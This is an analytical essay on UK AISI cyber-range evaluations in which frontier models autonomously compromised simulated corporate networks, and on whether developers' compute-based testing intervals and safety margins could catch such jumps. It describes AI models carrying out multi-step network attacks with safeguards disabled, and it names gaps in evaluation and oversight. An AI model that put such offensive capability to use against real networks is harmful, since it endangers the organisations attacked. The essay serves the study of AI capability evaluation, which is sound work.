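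Two versions of the same model can score quite differently. The later checkpoint completed twice as many attacks as the version AISI had already tested. It also completed Cooling Tower in three runs out of ten, which *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* describes as a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten.

### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges, the hardest of which is Zero Energy. It imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, no deliberately planted way in. AISI built it over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The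 National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, reviewed the design.

AISI tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Successful attacks | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

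The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) came out alongside the results. The "step change" in the title refers to AI's hacking ability, and the phrase would fit a steep but continuous capability curve as well as a discontinuous one. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the NCSC's view that it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks. The NCSC also warned against concluding that AI can now reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

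There are good reasons for that caution. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which make publicly released models refuse or limit help with hacking. The network had automated security controls but no security team watching for intruders and responding. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models had no login credentials but began roughly where an attacker with an existing foothold would.

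These conditions make it hard to apply the success rates to a real company. They matter less for comparing models, as long as GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access as the others. But the setup error may have moved the point where models begin to succeed. Without it, GPT-6 Astra might have failed some or all of its runs, and the steep part of the curve would have come later. AISI plans to run separate tests starting from outside the network and from a foothold inside it.

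### What a series of failures can rule out

If a model has a probability p of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because −ln 0.05 is very close to 3, and it is good for n above about 20. The same method gives a lower limit on the success rate when every run succeeds. For GPT-6 Astra, 11 successes in 11 runs give a lower limit of 0.05^(1/11), or 76%. If the interrupted run counted as a failure, the limit would be 66%.

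Thesis9 and EconoTimes give the number of runs for both Astra models, but for GPT-5.6 Sol they report only that every attempt failed. The table therefore shows what different numbers of failures for Sol would imply. The last column gives the smallest rise from Sol's success rate to GPT-6 Astra's that is compatible with both limits. Each limit has 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence.

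| Failed runs by GPT-5.6 Sol | Upper limit on its success rate | 3/n | Smallest rise to GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% | 13 points |
| 5 | 45% | 60% | 31 points |
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 50 points |
| 12 | 22% | 25% | 54 points |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 73 points |

Even three failures would show that GPT-6 Astra was better. If GPT-5.6 Sol had 12 runs, as the other two models did, the success rate on this range rose by at least 54 percentage points in one generation.

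The Last Ones provides much weaker evidence of a jump. Suppose Opus 4.6 also had ten attempts. If the two models were equally good and succeeded three times in total, all three successes would be Mythos Preview's about 11% of the time. A model with a true success rate of 10% fails ten attempts in a row 35% of the time. The first completion therefore depends partly on luck and on how many attempts the testers make.

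A developer could tighten the limit on the current model's success rate by running more tests. Showing with 95% confidence that a model succeeds less than 1% of the time would take 299 runs without a success. At GPT-6 Astra's median cost of $429 per run, these would cost about $128,000, although failed runs may cost more because they continue until the time or money runs out. A company that trains frontier models could afford this. The tighter limit matters because an attacker with a 22% chance per attempt is almost certain to succeed at least once in 20 independent attempts, while an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has only an 18% chance of doing so.

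However, more tests of GPT-5.6 Sol would not have shown how good GPT-6 Astra would be. Suppose the danger threshold is a 50% success rate. After 12 failures, the developer could certify the next model only if it knew that the rate could rise by no more than 28 points. Even after an unlimited number of failures, it could allow a rise of only 50 points. The actual rise from zero would have been at least 76 points, so a correct limit on steepness would have had to allow at least that much. The developer could not have learned that limit from any number of failures.

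All the runs also took place on one network. Twelve successes out of 12 put GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on Zero Energy above 78%. Estimating the share of well-defended networks that it could break into would require a sample of networks, and one success on one network puts the lower limit for that share at only 5%. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model found and exploited serious weaknesses in a range of targets but had no successful attacks against fully hardened ones.

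### Could the steady trend have predicted the result?

AISI also tracks hacking ability with a much smoother measure, the 80% time horizon on its suite of narrow hacking tasks. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon, measured with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the next two models that AISI reported on after the February trend, were both well above it. Leaving out any single earlier model had changed the trend's doubling time only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's results for software tasks implied 4.2 months. Checking whether a fit depends on any one past model is sensible, but it can't show whether the next model will follow the same trend. AISI itself describes the fitted curve as neither a prediction nor a law.

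By then the suite was also close to its limit. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. AISI could no longer tell how quickly the best models' reliability would fall as tasks got longer, and it needed that rate to forecast success on a harder range.

Even a reliable trend in horizons would have to be converted into a success rate on Zero Energy. One common form for the relationship is

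success rate = 1/(1 + exp(−k·log₂(H/T))),

where H is the model's 50% time horizon, T is the time that a skilled person would need for the task, and k is the steepness. Raising the success rate from 22% to 76% means raising k·log₂(H/T) by about 2.4.

If a model's 50% horizon is four times its 80% horizon, k is about 0.7, and the rise takes 3.5 doublings of the horizon, or more than 16 months at AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months. If the 50% horizon is only 1.2 times the 80% horizon, k is 5.3, and the rise takes less than half a doubling, or about two months.

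About two months passed between the two models. Mascellino (2026), in *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access*, reported a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol at the end of June, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September. The change from no successes to success on every attempt is therefore compatible with a steady trend in horizons, if success on Zero Energy depends steeply enough on the horizon. Such a steep dependence is plausible because Zero Energy is a single long task rather than an average over many.

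But AISI would have needed both k and T for this network to forecast the result. According to Thesis9, AISI cannot say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, and it raised its forecasts repeatedly during 2026. AISI could have predicted from the trend that models would eventually solve harder ranges, but not that one would solve this range the first time it was used.

Speed may have been the quantity that changed gradually. GPT-6 Astra's median time was 2.8 times GPT-6.2 Astra's, although both models succeeded in every completed run. If GPT-5.6 Sol was slower than GPT-6 Astra by the same factor, it would have needed about 118 hours, and most of its runs would have failed under any time limit well below that. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. If so, a forecaster with a good estimate of the time needed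 could have seen the change coming, but failed runs give only a lower limit on that time.

Scores on narrower tests would have been a poor guide. Irregular compared the same two models on sets of individual tasks. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, average scores rose from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks, from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, and from 51% to 52% on evading detection. A limit on steepness based on these scores would have been at most 15 points per generation.

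Scores this close to the maximum can hide large differences on long tasks. If each of 20 independent tasks has a 94% chance of success, all 20 succeed 29% of the time. With an 85% chance per task, all 20 succeed only 4% of the time. The Last Ones had a fixed list of 32 steps, so AISI could count partial progress between these two levels. Zero Energy has no planned route, which makes it harder to define in advance what counts as halfway.

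### An unknown distance between the models

OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, so nobody outside the company can calculate the slope per doubling. If GPT-5.6 Sol failed 12 times, and the success rate therefore rose by at least 54 points, the average slope depends on the unknown ratio:

| Training compute of GPT-6 Astra, relative to GPT-5.6 Sol | Average slope |
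|---|---|
| 2× | At least 54 points per doubling |
| 10× | At least 16 points per doubling |
| 100× | At least 8 points per doubling |

The limit in the first section's worked example was 15 points per doubling of compute. That limit would have held here only if OpenAI had increased compute at least twelvefold. If most of the improvement came from post-training or better data, the two models could have used similar amounts of raw compute, and the slope could be far steeper than any in the table.

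These are also only averages. AISI tested no model between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, so the success rate could have risen evenly over the whole distance or almost entirely within a small part of it. Testing a few intermediate checkpoints would help distinguish these cases. If some of them succeeded in about half of their runs, a developer would know that smaller steps could have given a warning. If every checkpoint always failed or always succeeded, the steep part would lie between two neighbouring checkpoints, and the developer would at least know it was no wider than the gap between them.

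OpenAI found out before GPT-6 Astra's release that the model might be dangerous. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, rates a model "Critical" for hacking if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from only a high-level goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High", and announced before releasing GPT-6 Astra that it could not rule out "Critical" for the new model. AISI's results later supported that rating. But OpenAI's warning came from preliminary tests of GPT-6 Astra itself, after the company had built a model capable of such attacks.

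## Testing intervals in developers' safety policies

The first safety policies of the large AI developers called for testing a model again each time its training compute had grown by a set factor, to catch dangerous abilities while the model was still in training. This limits how much a dangerous ability can grow between tests only if the ability rises slowly enough with compute. A developer that sets such an interval is therefore assuming a limit on how steeply abilities rise, even if its policy never mentions one.

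### The assumption inside an interval

Suppose a developer stops training when a test score comes within b points of the danger threshold, and tests each time compute grows by a factor r. The worst case is a model that scores just below the stopping point. Its training continues for another log₂(r) doublings before the next test, and in that time the score must not rise by more than b points. If it can rise by at most L points per doubling, the developer needs

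L·log₂(r) ≤ b, or L ≤ b/log₂(r).

A 20-point margin with fourfold intervals is therefore adequate only if the score never rises faster than 10 points per doubling.

Better prompts and tools use up the same margin. If they can add m points a month and t months may pass between tests, the condition becomes L·log₂(r) + m·t ≤ b. At 2 points a month, three months of improvements use up 6 of the 20 points, and the maximum allowed L falls to 7 points per doubling.

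### The first policies

Anthropic (2023) committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training runs, and every three months to account for improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It designed the tests to trigger at a level of capability below the one it was worried about, and aimed for a buffer of a sixfold increase in effective compute between the two levels. The buffer was larger than the testing interval so that training could safely continue during the tests.

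In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI promised to test its models as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled and after any major algorithmic breakthrough. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

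| First policy | Compute interval | Stated buffer | Steepest rise that a 20-point margin would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2× | No number | 20 points per doubling |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4× | 6× | 10 points per doubling |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6× | No number | 7.7 points per doubling |

The 20 points are only for comparison, since none of the companies stated its margin in points. Anthropic's buffer is measured in compute, but setting the trigger still required an assumption about steepness, because Anthropic had to estimate what a model with a sixth of the dangerous model's compute would score. If the danger threshold is 50% and the developer expects 10 points per doubling, the trigger belongs at about 24%. If the score really rises by 15 points per doubling, that trigger gives only a 3.3-fold buffer, which is smaller than the fourfold interval between tests. A sixfold buffer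 is enough for a fourfold interval only if the true steepness is no more than about 29% above the estimate and training stops during the tests.

Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute that a model would have needed to perform as well without any improvements in training techniques. It planned to track this through measures such as the model's prediction error on a test set. If a new model used no more raw compute than the last tested one, but matched the error that the old methods would have reached with four times as much, it would count as a fourfold increase and Anthropic would have to test it. This measure can miss gains from training a model to reason or to use hacking tools, because such training need not lower prediction error on ordinary text. The three-month rule covered part of this gap.

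Both American companies also allowed for later elicitation. Anthropic counted a model as dangerous if known techniques could make it dangerous for less than 1% of its training cost. OpenAI tested versions it had fine-tuned for the misuse in question. Neither method covers techniques that haven't been invented yet. Training Toolformer to use tools, for example, took well under 1% of the original compute but improved its results on some tests by far more than a sixfold buffer would cover.

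In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi thought the biggest danger in OpenAI's approach was failing to anticipate what would come next when "something discontinuous happens". The approach could also fail if capabilities rose continuously but used up the safety margin within one doubling.

### What replaced the intervals

Anthropic changed its rule first, in October 2024. It kept the fourfold interval but extended the three months to six. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter period had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. Anthropic also dropped the sixfold buffer and the 1% allowance, writing that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". In other words, Anthropic did not know the capability curve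 well enough to set a margin in advance. Instead, it required an argument that each model was "sufficiently far" from the danger threshold, with informal estimates of what further scaling would add.

Anthropic removed the fourfold interval when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the changelog gives no separate reason. The version in force since July requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish an analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. These triggers depend on a model's measured or apparent capability, so they apply only once the model exists.

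A testing interval set in months also becomes less protective as progress speeds up. To illustrate its threshold for automated research, Anthropic describes effective compute growing ninefold in a year, or 81-fold if the rate of progress doubles. If a developer relied only on a six-month interval, effective compute would grow threefold between tests at the slower rate and ninefold at the faster one. The steepest rise that a 20-point margin could cover would fall from 12.6 to 6.3 points per doubling of effective compute. If the developer instead tested after every fourfold increase in effective compute, the time between tests would shrink from 7.6 months to 3.8, but the margin would cover a rise of up to 10 points per doubling at either rate.

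In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe two other changes. Anthropic no longer implies that it will pause if it can't keep risks acceptable, because it believes a developer who stops alone would fall behind less careful ones. Testing limits overshoot only if the developer is ready to act on the results. Anthropic did, however, delay a training run in November 2026. The new policy also drops references to cyber operations without explanation, so it has no separate danger threshold for hacking. Williams and Freund still think an honest account of what Anthropic will do is better than a promise it would not keep.

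OpenAI changed its main trigger for testing from compute to deployment. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires tests of every frontier model that the company plans to release, of internal agents that substantially advance the frontier, and of existing models when new features or access mean the old assessment no longer applies. Its rules on which models to test don't set a compute interval. OpenAI can choose a checkpoint to test during development if its forecasts suggest severe risk before release, but this safeguard depends on the forecast. OpenAI says it updated the framework partly because advances in reasoning can unlock new abilities with less training than before, so it releases models more often and needs automated tests to keep up.

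OpenAI's 2025 framework treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what users may later achieve. This is right because elicitation errors mostly underestimate ability, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how far the true ability could exceed the bound. Under the framework, OpenAI now matches any fine-tuning before a test to the access it expects users to have, for example when it plans to release a model's weights.

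Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting this policy too. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, announced that the company was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained and tested at smaller scale. This resembles safe-set expansion, because small runs provide the evidence for a large one. But OpenAI wanted evidence about the model's behaviour and the company's safeguards, and it stated no limit on how much more capable the large run could make the model.

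In 2025, Google DeepMind replaced its numerical testing intervals with a plan to test its most powerful models regularly. If progress makes its safety buffer inadequate, it may test more often or lower the score that triggers an alert.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter asks developers of the most advanced models to define and justify trigger points for lighter tests throughout a model's life. Developers can base these trigger points on time, training compute, test-time compute, the stage of development or the tools and access a model has. The Code does not set a specific factor, such as a fourfold increase, for triggering a test.

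The Code requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for gains in capability after the assessment, tests that failed to draw out the model's full ability, and safeguards that may work less well than expected. The Code suggests considering how accurate similar assessments have been in the past, which would make a public record of forecasts useful. It leaves the size of the margin to the developer, who still has to find and defend a limit on how steeply capabilities can change.

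The Act itself uses compute differently, to decide which models the strictest rules cover. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold does not indicate how much an ability can change between two tests. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses legal compute thresholds of this kind, but the company's Preparedness Framework does not depend on them.

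### Safety cases based on inability

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The simplest kind for AI is an inability argument, which holds that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024), published by AISI, sets out a template for making this argument about hacking. The developer lists the ways a model could contribute to serious harm, chooses test tasks that represent the abilities each one requires, and specifies how to run the tests. It then argues from the results that the model lacks those abilities.

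A margin enters such an argument in two places. The tests may understate what the model can do, and the developer may want the conclusion to cover a model with more training. With an allowance E for the largest possible understatement, the Lipschitz rule becomes

test score + E + L·d ≤ danger threshold.

Suppose a model scores 15%, the threshold is 50%, and better elicitation could add up to 15 points. That leaves 20 points for growth, which is two doublings if each adds 10 points. For a model that will get no further training, d is zero and the developer does not need to bound the steepness of the training curve. An inability case is therefore much easier to make for an existing model than for its successor.

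Once a model has the ability, as GPT-6 Astra does according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the developer has to rely on safeguards instead. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and how to investigate misbehaviour by models. OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because of "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

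### Trading training compute for test-time compute

Testing intervals measured only in training compute don't account for capability gains from test-time compute. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates that a developer who cuts training compute by a factor of ten needs about 25 times as much test-time compute (1.4 orders of magnitude more) to reach the same performance. The estimate arose from a proposed international agreement to prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit developers might get around by letting smaller models work longer.

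The figure is less precise than it appears. It is based on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70%, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million, which is about 14 times as many, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. Smaller models tend to use less compute per token, so the ratio in compute may be lower. An earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson, which Ruiloba Portilla cites, ranged from one to two orders of magnitude.

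The table shows how much extra test-time compute would be equivalent to Anthropic's original interval and buffer at each of these rates.

| Test-time compute that replaces a tenfold increase in training | Equivalent of a fourfold interval | Equivalent of a sixfold buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 10× (low end of the earlier range) | 4× | 6× |
| 14× (from the token counts) | 5× | 8× |
| 25× (the stated estimate) | 7× | 12× |
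| 100× (high end of the earlier range) | 16× | 36× |

At the stated rate, a user who spends 12 times as many tokens as the testers did could use up the sixfold buffer without further training. AISI found that a 50-fold increase in tokens can still help recent models on hacking tasks, and at the same rate that increase would be equivalent to about 16 times the training compute. A single change in method can also exceed the buffer: reasoning models, which appeared in late 2024, improved results on some tests as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would.

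A developer could count both inputs together and test again whenever

(increase in training compute) × (increase in test-time compute)^(1/1.4) ≥ 4.

Doubling the training compute and using 2.6 times as many tokens would then be enough to require a new test. But the exponent is an average, and it varies between tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model gained about five times as much per extra token on a scientific programming test, but the smaller model gained more on a test of agents' tool use.

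Ruiloba Portilla concludes that limits on training compute are still useful, because scores eventually level off as token budgets grow and models with more training score higher at every budget. Ruiloba Portilla also found no consistent trend in the gain per token from one half-year to the next. On hacking tasks, however, AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones did, so even a carefully estimated exchange rate for hacking could soon be out of date.

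### The defence of fixed intervals

There are good practical reasons to test at fixed intervals of training compute. A developer can measure compute during a run without a theory of how capabilities emerge, and a fixed rule makes tests harder to postpone under commercial pressure. Frontier training compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020 on Epoch AI's trend, so testing at every fourfold increase would have required only six or seven rounds. However, thorough tests take staff time, as Anthropic found, and a model in mid-training may need fine-tuning before its results are informative.

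A testing interval is useful even if the assumed steepness is wrong, because if the tests detect the ability, they do so before training has gone more than one interval past the threshold. Under its 2023 policy, if Anthropic found that a model had already passed the next danger level, it would immediately lock down access to the model's weights, consider deleting them, and afterwards revise the policy, perhaps with more frequent tests.

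Aggregate trends are regular, which supports fairly long intervals between tests of broad abilities. For example, the forecasts by Krajewski and colleagues were off by an average of 2.0 points, a tenth of a 20-point margin.

Fourfold intervals look too long for single abilities. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose by an average of 19 points per doubling between its two largest models, so a 20-point margin would have required a test at about every twofold increase. In the best-known grokking experiment, accuracy rose by about 30 points per doubling of training time, so the same margin would have required a test at least every 1.6-fold increase. These are average slopes, so the intervals would have to be even shorter if part of the rise was steeper.

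On Zero Energy, the success rate rose by at least 54 points between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra if Sol failed 12 times. Testing at every fourfold increase in effective compute with a 20-point margin could have been adequate only if Astra took at least 42 times as much compute as Sol. If Astra took twice as much, OpenAI would have had to test at every 1.3-fold increase, or about 18 times in a hundredfold scale-up instead of three or four.
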